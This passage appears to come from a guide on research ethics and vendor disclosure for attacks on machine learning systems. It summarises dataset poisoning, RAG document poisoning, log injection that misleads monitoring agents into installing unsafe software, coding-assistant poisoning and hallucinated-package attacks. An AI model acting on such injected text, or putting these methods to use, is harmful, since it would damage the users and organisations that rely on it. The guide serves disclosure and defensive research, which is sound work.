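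The researchers could usually predict the copying time to within about 30 minutes. About a third of the corrections in their data took more than an hour. From these figures, they estimated that an attacker could get false text into 6.5% of English articles. The estimate leaves out defenses such as blocking an account that makes too many edits, so a real attacker would probably manage less. Of the 35 other language editions they studied, 22 were easier to poison than the English one.

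### How the researchers avoided poisoning anything

To find out whether people still downloaded the old datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains for each one and recorded the requests those domains received. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker who owned the domains could have poisoned. Their server returned a "not found" error for every image, so users' downloads went as they would have if nobody had bought the domains.

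Visitors to a domain's home page saw a notice that explained the study and offered to return the domain to its former owner. Nobody asked for a domain back. An institutional review board classed the study as exempt. The researchers also looked for signs that someone had already carried out the attack and found none.

They made no edits to Wikipedia. They could have measured the speed of corrections more accurately by adding false statements and timing the response, but they considered this unethical, so they estimated it from 18 months of public editing records instead. Their restraint supports the IEEE S&P committee's criticism of Wu and Lu, who had faced a similar choice with the Linux kernel.

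### Whom they told and what changed

Carlini and colleagues notified the maintainers of all ten datasets. They suggested adding a cryptographic hash for each image, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file is altered. After downloading the images, a user's software can recompute each hash and discard any image whose hash does not match.

Six datasets adopted the hashes: CC3M, CC12M, LAION-400M and three parts of LAION-5B. A hash protects users only if their software checks it. Two older face datasets already had hashes, but most of the popular download scripts ignored them. The researchers therefore wrote a checking option for img2dataset, the tool that made about three-quarters of the requests to their domains. This was probably their most useful step, because one change to a shared tool could protect users of many datasets.

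The defense rejects many harmless images, because websites often resize or compress their pictures, which changes the hash but not how the picture looks. When the researchers downloaded CC3M again in 2023, 2.9 million of its 3.3 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A user who required a match would lose more than 60% of the available images. Many users will probably leave the check off, so adoption by six datasets does not mean that most new models are protected.

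The group also told researchers at Wikimedia, the organization behind Wikipedia, about the problem, and they acknowledged it before the paper came out. The group recommended copying articles in random order over 24 hours, which would protect about 89.5% of them from a single badly timed edit. Alternatively, Wikimedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. The paper does not report that Wikimedia adopted either proposal.

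Three datasets released after the first version of the paper still had no hashes, and their creators were not among the people Carlini's group had originally notified. Researchers can reach people who will build datasets in the future only by publishing. This is a strong argument for publishing poisoning research even when some of the people affected have not acted.

### Poisoning as a tool for artists

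IEEE S&P 2024 also included a paper whose authors wanted people to use their attack. Shan, Ding and colleagues at the University of Chicago designed *Nightshade* for artists who object to companies training image generators on their work. An artist runs a picture through the program before posting it. The picture looks almost unchanged to a person, but a model trained on it learns the wrong association, so a request for a dog might eventually produce a cat.

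The attack needs few images because a generator's billions of training pictures may include only thousands for a particular word. In the researchers' tests, fewer than 100 poisoned images were enough to control what Stable Diffusion XL produced for a chosen prompt. The effect also spread to related words. The researchers released the program to the public in January 2024.

The case for releasing the poisoning tool rests on ownership and consent. Artists alter their own pictures and post them on their own pages, while an attacker who buys expired domains replaces other people's pictures. A developer can avoid the poison by licensing images or by respecting a website's request not to be copied, which artists have few other ways to enforce. The researchers said they wanted to make training on unlicensed images more expensive, so that paying for licenses would become the better choice.

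This argument is weaker if poisoned pictures reach people who did nothing wrong. Other users may repost an image with no sign that it is poisoned, and a university might collect the copy in good faith for a research dataset. People who use the finished model would also get wrong results, though they had no say in its training. Small companies often cannot afford to look for altered images the way large ones can. The program also cannot check who is using it, so someone could poison pictures of a competitor's product as easily as an artist could protect a portfolio.

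Notifying vendors has little purpose here, because the tool is meant to deter developers, and early notice would mainly help them filter out the poisoned pictures and continue copying. Releasing the tool is defensible as long as artists use it on their own work and label that work where they can, because the harm then falls mostly on those who copy without permission. The release would be much harder to defend if the poisoned pictures could affect medical or safety systems. The 2027 IEEE S&P rule on discussing misuse would apply to a similar tool.

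### Retrieval systems and coding assistants

Newer poisoning papers describe attacks on the text a model is given when it answers a question. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents and gives the best matches to the model along with the user's question. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) showed that an attacker can exploit this search by writing a document in two parts. One part resembles the expected question, so the search selects the document, and the other contains a false statement that leads the model to the attacker's answer. Five such documents per question succeeded about 90% of the time in collections of millions of documents.

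The researchers worked on their own copies of public collections, so they misled no real users. Telling the model's developer about such an attack is reasonable but may achieve little, because the model answered from the documents it received, as instructed. The company that built the search software can change how it selects documents. The organization that runs the collection can restrict who adds to it. If a hospital's assistant uses an internal wiki that every employee can edit, the hospital has to fix the flaw itself.

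Attackers can also poison system logs. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Dario Pasquini and colleagues, accepted by USENIX for 2026) examines AI agents that monitor a company's computers, read error logs and try to repair faults. An outsider can send a website a faulty request that contains a misleading explanation of the problem. The website logs the error, and the agent later reads the explanation and may act on it, for example by installing an unsafe version of a program.

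The attack worked without prior knowledge of the target system. Pasquini's team built a defense that removes untrusted text from the records before an agent reads them. It reliably stopped the attack without affecting the agent's normal work. The developer of the monitoring product is the right recipient for the disclosure, because it decides which records the agent sees. The company that trained the underlying model would be a useful second contact, but it cannot clean every customer's logs.

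Coding assistants learn from public code, which anyone can publish, including attackers. In *You Autocomplete Me* (USENIX Security 2021), Schuster and colleagues made an assistant suggest outdated and insecure encryption settings by adding a few specially written files to its training data. The assistant's developer can screen its training data, and the website that hosts the code can remove the files. Programmers who accepted a bad suggestion remain exposed until they fix their own software.

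Attackers can also exploit a model's errors without altering its training data. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., USENIX Security 2025) reports that 16 models, when asked to write code, often recommended software packages that did not exist. Commercial models did so in at least 5.2% of cases on average, and open-weight models in 21.7%. An attacker can publish a malicious package under one of the invented names and wait for programmers to install it.

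When assistants invent package names, the package registry may be able to act fastest. It can reserve the names that models invent most often, which protects users of every assistant at once. The assistants' developers can check each suggested name against the registry, but this will not help once an attacker has registered the name. A team that finds such names should therefore notify both the registry and the developers, and give the registry the list privately.

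### When to involve a coordination body

A researcher may know which part needs repair without knowing everyone who runs it. Thousands of organizations may use the same search software, and nobody outside them has a complete list. A coordination body is most useful in this situation. CISA, the US agency that USENIX suggests, and the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can take a report, look for the affected organizations, send them the details privately and publish a notice. Researchers in other countries can usually turn to a national equivalent.

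Vulnerability coordinators accept some reports about AI. In April 2025, the CERT Coordination Center published a notice about jailbreaks that worked on several companies' chatbots. A notice from a known coordinator may get attention from a vendor that ignored a student's email.

A coordinator cannot repair the flaw, however, and generally cannot force a private company to do so. Its procedures suit products with a known vendor and version number but work poorly for a list of web addresses maintained by two volunteers. Carlini's group probably did better by writing to the maintainers directly and supplying code. For model extraction from one company's API, a coordinator mostly adds delay unless the company fails to respond.

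Authors should contact the people they can identify and use a coordinator to reach the rest. They should say in each report who else has received it. Otherwise, a dataset's maintainer and the download tool's developer may each assume the other is handling the problem.

The table lists the usual recipients for each type of attack. A single product may be open to several types, such as a coding assistant that also searches the web.

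| Attack | Whom to notify | Possible fix | Who stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction through an API | The company that runs the API | Return less detail, or restrict settings that reveal more in combination | Model owners, if the attacker is willing to pay for more queries |
| Prompt stealing | The marketplace or service that holds the prompts | Watermarks that identify stolen copies | Sellers whose images are already public |
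| Training-data extraction from a hosted model | The model's developer, and in some cases the person concerned | Block the prompt and filter the output; prepare the next model's data differently | People whose details the model still holds |
| Training-data extraction from an open-weight model | The model's developer | Release a better version | People whose details are in downloaded copies |
| Poisoning a list of web addresses | The dataset's maintainer and the developers of download tools | Publish hashes and check them | Users who downloaded poisoned images earlier or skip the check |
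| Poisoning website snapshots | The organization that makes the snapshots | Copy pages in random order, or wait for corrections | Users of older snapshots |
| Poisoning documents or logs that a model reads | The developer of the search or monitoring product, and the organizations that run it | Restrict who can add text; remove untrusted text | Organizations that nobody has identified |
| Poisoning a coding assistant's training data | The assistant's developer and the site that hosts the code | Screen the training data and remove the files | Programmers who already accepted insecure suggestions |
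| Malicious packages under names that models invent | The package registry and the assistants' developers | Reserve common invented names; check suggestions | Programmers who already installed a malicious package |

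## Timing vendor notification around peer review

The customary disclosure window is 90 days, but none of the four conferences currently sets a length, and their review schedules are independent of disclosure windows. Authors therefore have to choose a notification date that gives the vendor enough time before the paper appears.

### The steps in order

The four conferences have no shared procedure for notifying a vendor. Hantke and colleagues point to a 2023 proposal by Reidsma and colleagues for a common guideline, written as questions that authors would ask themselves. Until the conferences adopt something like it, a team can work through seven steps:

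1. Record the finding. On the day the attack first works, write down the date, the model's exact version name, the settings, the prompts and the number of attempts that succeeded. A reviewer may later ask how long the team waited.
2. Choose the channel. Start with the vendor's published security or safety address, and ask for an encrypted channel if the report contains personal data.
3. Send a reproducible report. An engineer who has never heard of the team should be able to repeat the attack from the report alone. It also needs the success rate, the likely harm, any fix the team can suggest and a list of everyone else who received it.
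4. Agree on a date. Propose a calendar date for publication in the first message, because the team may count 90 days from sending the report while the vendor counts from its first reply.
5. Follow up. Keep a dated record of every message, including those that got no answer.
6. Retest. Run the same attack again after the vendor reports a fix, and once more shortly before publication.
7. Publish on the agreed date, and tell the vendor a few days ahead.

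Security companies that report many flaws have fixed rules for following up, which a research team could borrow. Praetorian waits seven days for a vendor to help set up a secure channel, then sends the description by ordinary email. ZeroPath publishes after 60 days if the maintainer replies within the first 21, or earlier if a fix comes out.

### A report sent on November 15

Suppose the three researchers with the rewriting program send their report on November 15, 2026, and then submit their paper to the second cycle of USENIX Security '27. The table combines their disclosure window with USENIX's announced dates. The two follow-up dates are suggestions based on the companies' rules.

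| Day | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | November 15, 2026 | The team sends its report |
| 7 | November 22 | If nobody has replied, the team tries a second channel |
| 21 | December 6 | If there is still no reply, the team contacts a coordination body |
| 65 | January 19, 2027 | Registration deadline; title and author list become final |
| 72 | January 26 | Submission deadline |
| 75 | January 29 | Last day to upload artifacts |
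| 90 | February 13 | The disclosure window ends |
| 114 | March 9 | Early rejections |
| 144–151 | April 8–15 | Rebuttal period |
| 172 | May 6 | Decisions |
| 200 | June 3 | Final versions due |
| 269 | August 11 | USENIX publishes the paper |

The researchers submit 18 days before the window ends. This does not shorten the window, because reviewers have to keep submissions confidential. In the paper, the researchers can state when they notified the company and when the window will end, but they probably can't report the final outcome. They cannot change the paper after January 26 or the artifacts after January 29.

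The window closes almost eight weeks before the rebuttal period starts, so the researchers can tell the reviewers whether the company responded and whether the attack still works. If they waited until the rebuttal period to notify the company, they could report only that they had sent an email.

February 13 is a Saturday, so it would be kinder to agree on Monday, February 15, when the company's staff are at work. The researchers must then choose whether to publish in February or wait for August. Waiting gives the company almost three times the usual window, which helps if it needs to retrain a model and has given a date for finishing. But waiting also delays any precautions users could take. February is the better choice if the company has finished its repair or shown no sign of starting one.

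Early notification also keeps a rejection from delaying the disclosure schedule. If USENIX rejects the paper on March 9, the company has already had its 90 days and the team can publish elsewhere at any time. Researchers who wait for acceptance before notifying the company would have to leave the flaw unreported while they submit to the next conference, and possibly to the one after that.

### Preprints

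Researchers often post a preprint on a site such as arXiv the day they submit, partly to show that they had the idea first. USENIX and IEEE S&P allow this. NDSS does not encourage preprints but does not forbid them.

An attack paper is effectively published when its preprint goes online. If the three researchers had posted theirs on January 26, the company would have had 72 days instead of 90. A public talk explaining the attack would have had the same effect. They could have avoided the problem by holding the preprint for 18 days or by asking the company whether 72 days was enough. To post the preprint on submission day and still give the company 90 days, they would have had to send the report by October 28.

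The 90-day disclosure window is customary, and a shorter one can be reasonable if the vendor knows about it from the start. Under a 60-day limit like ZeroPath's, the window in this example would have ended on January 14. Shortening a window without warning is worse than choosing a short one at the start, because the vendor may have scheduled its repair for the last two weeks of the original window.

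### Embargo requests

USENIX's optional embargo until the symposium opens matters mainly in the first cycle. Suppose a team in that cycle notified the vendor on November 12, the last day of the rebuttal period. Final versions are due on January 14, 2027, which is day 63, and USENIX posts the papers after that. The 90 days end on February 10, so without the embargo the paper could become public before then.

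The team can request an embargo by email after submitting its final version. The deadline is February 11, but USENIX gives no exact date for posting the papers, so it is safer to send the email the same day. An embargoed paper stays private until August 11, with no option for an earlier release. A team that wants to publish in mid-February could post its own preprint, but should check with USENIX first, because USENIX asks for the right to publish first.

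In the second cycle, authors can ask for an embargo until July 1. The request appears to have no effect, because USENIX already plans to publish those papers on August 11. If a vendor needs until September to finish a repair, authors should raise this with the program chairs well before the final version is due.

### Less time at IEEE S&P

IEEE S&P leaves a much shorter gap between acceptance and publication, which can narrow the disclosure window. Authors have up to a month after acceptance to prepare their final version, and IEEE then publishes it immediately. In the second cycle of the 2026 edition, submissions were due on November 13, 2025, and decisions on March 9, 2026, so a team that used the full month would have finished its paper around April 9.

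| Date the team notifies the vendor | Day 90 | Days until publication around April 9, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| November 13, 2025 (submission) | February 11, 2026 | 147 |
| January 9, 2026 | April 9 | 90 |
| February 17, 2026 (rebuttal deadline) | May 18 | 51 |

A team could therefore meet the notification deadline and publish 51 days later. That is longer than the 45 days IEEE S&P once described as the shortest ethical window, but it is short for a company that has to retrain a model. To allow 90 days, the team would have had to notify the vendor more than five weeks before the rebuttal deadline. The IEEE call offers no routine embargo like USENIX's, so a team that needs more time has to ask the chairs.

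ACM CCS is the slowest to publish. Its official publication date is the first day of the conference, which in 2026 was November 15, 305 days after the first submission deadline and 200 days after the second. Authors rarely need to worry that the proceedings will appear too soon. The long wait is more likely to tempt them to post a preprint early or put off notifying the vendor.

### The HotCRP breach

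All four conferences collect submissions through HotCRP, a web-based peer review system. On January 16, 2026, two days after the first submission deadline for CCS 2026, an attacker used a flaw in HotCRP to download the PDFs and attachments of about 500 papers. Kohler (2026) explained in *Security notice 202601* that the flaw let any author download documents from any submission, but not target a specific one. The flaw did not expose author or reviewer names.

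HotCRP's developers had introduced the flaw on October 11, 2025, more than three months earlier. Kohler fixed it and found no evidence of bulk downloads from other conferences. On the same day, two researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, reported a separate flaw that could have let an attacker run programs on the server. Kohler also fixed that flaw, which had been in the code since April 2024.

The CCS chairs wrote to the affected authors on the day of the breach. ACM CCS (2026) kept a timestamped copy of the stolen files, in case authors later suspected someone of taking their ideas, and went ahead with the reviews. The chairs were mainly concerned about plagiarism. With an attack paper, a thief may also have working instructions for exploiting a flaw the vendor doesn't know about.

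The CCS breach is a strong reason to notify the vendor before submitting. A submission sits on a server the authors don't control, for 100 days between submission and decision in the USENIX example. The thief at CCS had the papers before the chairs had assigned them to any reviewer, so notifying the vendor at the rebuttal would have been two months too late.

How long before submission a team notifies the vendor also matters. A team that wrote to the vendor on the CCS deadline gave it a head start of only two days. In the USENIX example, the company would have had 72 days to fix the flaw before the paper reached the server. Authors who learn that their submission has leaked should tell the vendor the same day, even if they notified it long before. The vendor may want to release a partial fix at once, and waiting until the agreed publication date may no longer protect anyone.

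Author names can also leak. In November 2025, the machine learning conference ICLR learned that a bug in OpenReview, the website it uses for peer review, had revealed the identities of authors and reviewers. OpenReview fixed the bug within about an hour, but a dataset with details of 10,000 submissions was already circulating. Anonymity during review is still worth protecting, but a team should not rely on it for safety, for instance if it fears legal action from a vendor.

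### Keeping the submission anonymous

Notifying a vendor does not break the rules on anonymous review. USENIX and IEEE S&P both expressly allow authors to disclose flaws to vendors while a paper is under review. The vendor can know the researchers' names and university, and can read a draft if that helps it understand the attack.

The vendor should not learn where the paper is under review. IEEE tells authors not to name the conference when they discuss submitted work with others. The 2027 committee includes employees of Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, so someone who has read a vendor report could later receive the same attack as an anonymous submission and would know who wrote it.

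IEEE S&P also forbids authors from contacting committee members about their submission. A team that emails a company's researchers directly during review, as Rivasseau did with researchers at Anthropic, should first check whether any of them are on the committee.

Notifying the vendor before registration makes conflicts of interest easier to handle, because the team may already know which employees dealt with its report. For 2026, USENIX asked authors to declare a conflict with anyone who could identify them from earlier conversations about the work, but the 2027 list of conflicts omits this. A team that has corresponded with a committee member can still explain the situation to the chairs.

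A sentence in the paper such as "we notified the vendor on November 15, and it confirmed the flaw on December 2" gives reviewers what they need without identifying anyone. IEEE S&P bans full CVE identifiers, the catalog numbers for publicly known software flaws, because a reviewer could look one up and find the discoverer's name. The same reasoning applies to the vendor's case number, a link to a page thanking the team, and the name of the employee who replied. Log files also need checking because they may name the account that sent the queries.

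The vendor can also reveal the authors' identities by thanking them publicly when it releases a fix. The authors can ask the vendor to leave out their names until the conference has decided. If the vendor refuses, the fix should still go ahead, because protecting users matters more than an anonymous review. Authors who post a preprint under their own names face a similar problem. For 2026, USENIX warned them against timing announcements, or using its paper template, in ways that seemed meant to tell reviewers who they were.

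### Many vendors and one publication date

A single vendor can agree to a date in one exchange of emails, but when a flaw affects a whole industry, some companies will fix it early, some late and some not at all. Whisper Leak is a well-documented recent case. This side-channel attack infers information from by-products such as timing instead of breaking the encryption.

Chat services usually send an answer in pieces while the model is still generating it. Encryption hides the words, but the size of each encrypted piece equals the size of its text plus a constant. Anyone who can watch the connection, such as an internet provider or a person on the same Wi-Fi network, can see the sizes of the pieces and the time between them. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, trained a program to use these patterns to recognize questions about the legality of money laundering.

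The experiment used 100 versions of a question about money laundering and 11,716 unrelated questions. The results projected that if only about one conversation in 10,000 concerned money laundering, the program could pick out a fifth of those conversations with no false alarms for 17 of the 28 models tested. The projection is uncertain because real traffic is more varied than the test questions, but a government could use the same method to look for people asking about protests.

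McDonald and Bar Or started notifying vendors in June 2025, with help from the security response center at Microsoft, where they both work. They sent vendors detailed descriptions, and a demonstration on request. They reported notifying 28 providers, but their results cover 28 models hosted by 11 companies, so they may have contacted fewer than 28 companies.

OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined, and several never answered despite repeated reminders. The paper came out in November.

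A strict 90-day window would have ended between August 30 and September 28, depending on the day in June when the first reports went out. Publication then would have come before Microsoft's fix and perhaps before Mistral's. By waiting until November, McDonald and Bar Or protected both companies' customers. The wait also helped Microsoft, their employer and the last of the four vendors to act. Outside researchers might have been less patient, but the extension is easy to defend because vendors were making visible progress.

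OpenAI had added a field of random text to each piece of an answer to disguise that piece's length, and Microsoft adopted the same method. In the retest, the attack's score on one model hosted by Microsoft fell only from 97.5% to 92.9%, where 100% means finding every target conversation without false alarms. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) nevertheless described the remaining risk as no longer practical.

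This is plausible, because a small drop in the score can ruin the attack when the topic is rare. In the main experiment, a model with a score of 93.4% gave no false alarms when it was set to catch 5% of the target conversations, but about 98% of its alarms were false when it was set to catch 10%. Still, the paper reports that the fix was partial in the retest. Timing patterns remain, and a better attack might use them.

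### When a vendor is silent or declines

McDonald and Bar Or had already waited more than four months for the providers that had not answered. Waiting longer to publish would have delayed useful advice for those providers' customers. Microsoft told users to avoid very sensitive topics on networks they don't trust, use a VPN, or choose a provider that had added protection.

If the vendor doesn't reply, the team should keep its publication date. It tries a second channel, then a coordination body, and repeats the date in every message. About a month before publication, it can send the vendor a draft of the paper, which may reach someone who overlooked a short email. If there is still no reply, the team should run the attack again before publishing, since the vendor may have fixed the problem without replying. It then publishes on schedule and lists its attempts to contact the vendor.

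If a vendor declines to fix the flaw, the team should ask why, since the vendor may have misunderstood the attack or may know something that makes it harmless in practice. A demonstration sometimes settles the matter. If the vendor still declines and no other vendor is involved, the team has no fix to wait for and can reasonably publish before day 90, after giving the vendor notice. If other vendors are working on fixes, the team should keep the shared date, because publishing early would expose their customers too.

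A vendor's request for more time is worth granting if the vendor can describe what it has done and say when it will finish. In the USENIX example, a company that asked for an extra month would have until mid-March. The paper would still not appear until August, so the team would lose only the chance to post an early preprint. If the vendor asks again without visible progress, the team has good reason to refuse.

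The paper should report the vendors' responses, as USENIX required in 2026. McDonald and Bar Or named the four companies that had fixed the flaw but not those that had refused or ignored them. Naming the others would have helped customers choose a service, but it would also have shown attackers which services to target. The omission probably protected those companies very little, because the published results covered only 11.

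### When the model is replaced

Companies often replace commercial models, so the reported model may be gone before the 90 days are over. If the company in the USENIX example releases a new version on January 10, day 56, the researchers should run a small test on it that week, using the same requests and settings as before.

If the attack still works, the researchers should send the company the new results and keep the original date. The company has known about the method since November, and restarting the 90 days for every new version could postpone publication indefinitely. An exception makes sense if the attack has become much more dangerous, for instance because the new version can send email or run programs.

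If the attack fails on the replacement model, the team needs to find out whether the old version is still available. Companies often keep older models running for business customers who have built products on them. Those customers remain exposed, so the window should continue. Once the company has withdrawn the old version everywhere, the window no longer protects anyone on that service, and the team can ask to publish early. The team should also check the company's other models, which may not have changed.

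If an attack fails on a new version of a model, that doesn't prove the company acted on the report. The new version may resist the attack by accident, and a slightly different prompt may still succeed. Researchers can report that the attack worked on the old version until a certain date and failed on the new one, without claiming credit for a fix.

Reviewers may also be unable to repeat the experiment once the vendor replaces the model, so the team should save the model's complete answers, with dates, before that happens. At USENIX, the final version is due on June 3, ten weeks before publication. A last test at the end of May would let the team report which current models are still vulnerable.

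## Writing the ethics section and choosing what to release

By the time a team submits its paper, it should know whom it has told about the attack and how they responded. It still has to account for its conduct in the ethics section and decide which artifacts to publish. These tasks can conflict because conferences want authors to limit harm but also to share code, prompts and data that someone could use to cause it.

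### The stakeholder analysis

A stakeholder is any person or organization that the research may affect. For 2025, USENIX told authors that they had to consider ethics thoroughly but did not have to follow its guidelines precisely. The stakeholder analysis that USENIX introduced for 2026, and that ACM CCS adopted, has five steps:

1. List everyone the work may affect, including companies, the research team and society at large.
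2. Describe how the experiments may have affected each of them, and how publication may affect them now and later. The Menlo principles are the suggested starting point.
3. Explain what the team did to reduce each harm.
4. State which harms remain.
5. Explain why the team decided to do the research, and separately why it decided to publish.

In the second step, USENIX counts both tangible harms, such as lost money, and violations of rights. Studying data that people expected to stay private may violate their rights even if it causes no tangible harm.

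The fifth step needs two answers because the experiment and the paper can pose very different risks. Researchers who poison a private copy of a dataset endanger nobody until they publish the method. In training-data extraction, much of the harm may occur during the experiment, when researchers read a stranger's address, even if they never publish it. USENIX also told authors that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to do the research or not to publish it. A team that decides against publishing can still report the flaw to the vendor.

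Many authors find the first step difficult. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (Davis, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has a checklist of 13 types of stakeholder. Five are usually direct stakeholders, who take part in the research or deal with it, such as the system's operators and the people whose data the team uses. The other eight, such as end users and public institutions, usually feel the consequences indirectly.

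The list also includes adversaries because they could use the paper to harm everyone else. Their gains shouldn't count as a benefit. One of the guide's examples is a tool that finds flaws in the networking software of small devices. Davis and colleagues point out that attackers could use the same tool on products the researchers never tested.

An incomplete list of affected groups can hide the main risk. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) traces how software projects use AI models that already have a public security warning. Its ethics appendix names four groups: the projects' developers, the models' creators, the platforms that host both, and the security researchers and practitioners who may act on the findings. It omits the people who run the finished programs, though an attacker would probably harm them first. The appendix also acknowledges that attackers could use the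 findings, and its authors write that they considered this in "determining the appropriate level of disclosure". That passage would be more useful to a reviewer if it named the level they chose.

USENIX's 2026 guidelines link to two ethics sections from that year's first cycle, one on cryptography and one on machine learning, as examples for authors to follow.

### Weighing harms or respecting rights

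Two careful people can complete the same analysis and reach opposite decisions. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (Kohno, Acar and Loh, 2023), written by security researchers and a moral philosopher, explains why by comparing two ethical traditions. A consequentialist adds up the benefits and harms of each option and picks the one with the best total. A deontologist asks what duties people owe one another. In the strict version of deontology the paper uses, nobody may violate one person's rights just to help others, however many there are.

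In one of their scenarios, a company uses an AI model to match job applicants with employers. People suspect that the model discriminates by race and gender, and some think outsiders could manipulate it. Thieves steal the model and every application the company has received and post them online. A research group downloads a copy and wants to find out whether the model is biased and how an attacker could manipulate it. Many applicants then ask for every copy to be permanently deleted, but the researchers would have to keep the data after publication in case the company disputes their results.

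A consequentialist would study the data because the theft has already done its damage, the paper would identify nobody, and the scenario assumes that future use of the system will be a hundred times greater. A deontologist would refuse because the applicants have a right to privacy and have asked for deletion, and because the researchers would be using them solely as a means to help other people.

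Kohno and colleagues don't recommend either tradition over the other. They deliberately gave the scenario only two options and little uncertainty, but real projects usually have more of both. For example, a real team might test the company's live service with invented applications to learn something about its bias without using the stolen files.

A training-data extraction paper raises a similar conflict. The privacy objection is stronger in one respect, because the researchers extract the personal details themselves, whereas in the scenario thieves had already posted them. It is weaker in another, because the people affected haven't asked for their data to be deleted, although that is usually because they don't know it is involved. Asking for their consent doesn't solve the problem. Kohno and colleagues argue that even contacting the applicants would mean using their stolen data, and writing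 to an extracted address would likewise mean using the extracted data.

Under the USENIX 2026 guidelines, authors should explain which path they chose and why when the two approaches disagree. For an extraction paper, they could reasonably answer that the public benefit justifies measuring how much the model leaks, but not keeping or printing names, because a count is equally good evidence of the leak. A strict deontologist would still object to the extraction itself. The authors should acknowledge this objection, since a reviewer who shares it will notice the omission.

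It also helps to say which kind of ethical argument the paper relies on. The security researchers on Kohno's team had repeatedly seen committees fail to agree on whether a paper was ethical. Such disputes are harder to resolve when some members are weighing outcomes and others are defending rights, and neither side realizes that they are arguing on different grounds.

In another scenario, a committee member learns from a confidential submission of a serious, unreported flaw in their own employer's product. Warning the employer could protect millions of users, but the member has promised to keep submissions secret. Authors who notify the vendor before submitting spare the reviewer this choice.

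Kohno and colleagues also describe a case in which notifying the company privately would do harm. The company would sue to block the paper and would not fix the flaw, so its users would remain exposed without knowing it. This argument against private notification works only if the researchers know the company would respond this way. In a variation, they know only that other companies in the industry behave this way, which is closer to what a real team would know. Authors who rely on this argument should cite evidence, such as earlier lawsuits by the same company.

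Both frameworks make it easy to defend a decision the authors have already made. By the time they write the section, they have results and a deadline, and they can usually find a principle that supports publishing. USENIX suggested that they ask how someone not involved in the research would judge it. A colleague from another group can answer that better than they can, and they should preferably ask before the experiments begin.

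### A weak ethics section

Suppose four researchers discover that an unusual formatting instruction makes a company's chatbot print text from its training data. They send 20,000 queries and recover 1,240 distinct passages that match public web pages. Of these, 31 contain a private person's contact details. The team plans to submit its paper to USENIX Security '27 on January 26, 2027. A weak ethics section might read:

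> We used our own accounts and a publicly available model. Any personal information in the model's output was already on the internet. Our review board determined that the study was not human-subjects research. We followed responsible disclosure. We believe the benefits of this work outweigh its risks, and we will release our code and data to support future research.

Every sentence in the section could be true, but the reviewers would learn almost nothing about disclosure. The section omits whom the team told and when, how the recipients responded, and what risk remains. "Responsible disclosure practices" could mean a detailed report sent in September or an email sent the night before the deadline.

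The other sentences have problems too. The claim that the information was already online does not address contextual integrity. The review board decided only whether the study fell under its jurisdiction, as happened with the hypocrite commits study. If the authors keep their promise to release all their data, they will publish the contact details of 31 people.

Published papers contain similar wording. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) has an ethics statement that emphasizes "the importance of responsible disclosure" without naming anyone its authors told. The omission matters less there because they worked only with GPT-Neo, an open model, and the Pile, a public dataset, so there was no hosted service to repair. The same wording would be inadequate in a paper on a commercial chatbot.

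### A sound version

The sound version begins with a table, which takes up less of the page than prose:

| Who | Effect of the experiments | Effect of publication | What the team did | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 31 people whose details the model printed | Two researchers saw the details | Attackers may try to extract more | Gave the vendor the passages over a secure channel; masked the details and deleted the originals | The model may still contain the details, and these people don't know |
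| The chatbot's vendor | Computing for 20,000 queries; staff time | Attackers may try the method; publicity | Paid the normal price, spread the queries over ten days and reported the flaw | A reworded instruction sometimes works |
| Vendors of similar chatbots | None | Attackers may try the method on their products | Notified four of them | Vendors the team doesn't know about |
| Writers whose pages the model copied | The team held copies of their text | Evidence that the model contains their work | Will release a way to check a passage without printing it | Writers who never hear of the study |
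| The research team | Possible breach of the terms of service | The vendor may sue | Took legal advice; let members leave the project | The vendor has made no promise not to sue |

The text then covers the disclosure and the two decisions:

> We found the behavior on September 14, 2026, and reported it to the vendor and four other companies on September 16. The vendor confirmed it on September 22 and blocked the instruction on November 6. Two of the other companies replied that the instruction did not work on their models, and two did not answer. On January 11, 2027, the original instruction produced no training text in 2,000 queries, but a reworded version produced 12 passages, none with contact details. We told the vendor the next day, and it has not given us a date for a fix. This paper explains the method but omits the exact wording. We ran the experiments because open-weight models could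 not show whether this vendor's safeguards prevent extraction. We could not ask the 31 people for consent without using the details we had extracted. Some readers will consider the experiments a violation of those people's privacy, whatever the benefit. We decided to publish because the vendor has had 132 days to respond, the original instruction no longer works, and other developers need the method to test their own models.

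A reviewer who disagrees with this team can see exactly which decisions to dispute. They might say that two researchers should not have read the contact details when a program could have counted them, or that the team should have waited for the second repair.

A statement that the vendor has fixed the problem means little unless the authors say how many times they retried the attack. If an attack fails 10 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. After 2,000 failures, the upper limit is about 0.15%. The formula for this limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n) for n failed attempts, if the attempts are independent.

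*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) has an ethics section with this kind of detail. The paper tests how often newer models recommend software packages that do not exist. Its author sent the main list of invented names to the security team of PyPI, the Python package registry, and to the security company Socket on April 29, 2026, and both reviewed it. The section also explains that npm, the JavaScript registry, did not get a report because its security mailbox no longer accepted outside messages and its support portal sent people to an unsuitable bounty program.

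The author registered none of the names and printed none that an outsider could register. Earlier versions of the paper included a table of ten names and a few examples, and in the section the author acknowledges that those names are already public. The weakest part is that the author planned to share the model-specific results with the companies behind the models but had not yet done so, and a reviewer might ask why the companies had to wait.

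Some teams discover harm only after the experiment. USENIX's 2026 advice was to admit the harm, document it and explain any remedy, though the committee could still reject the paper. Researchers who foresaw the harm could not go ahead anyway and then advise future researchers to avoid it.

### What the artifact rules require

Under its *Ethics and open science policy*, USENIX Security may immediately reject a paper, even after conditional acceptance, if the authors do not share their artifacts publicly and permanently. Attack papers can rarely meet that standard in full, so the calls for papers contain exceptions.

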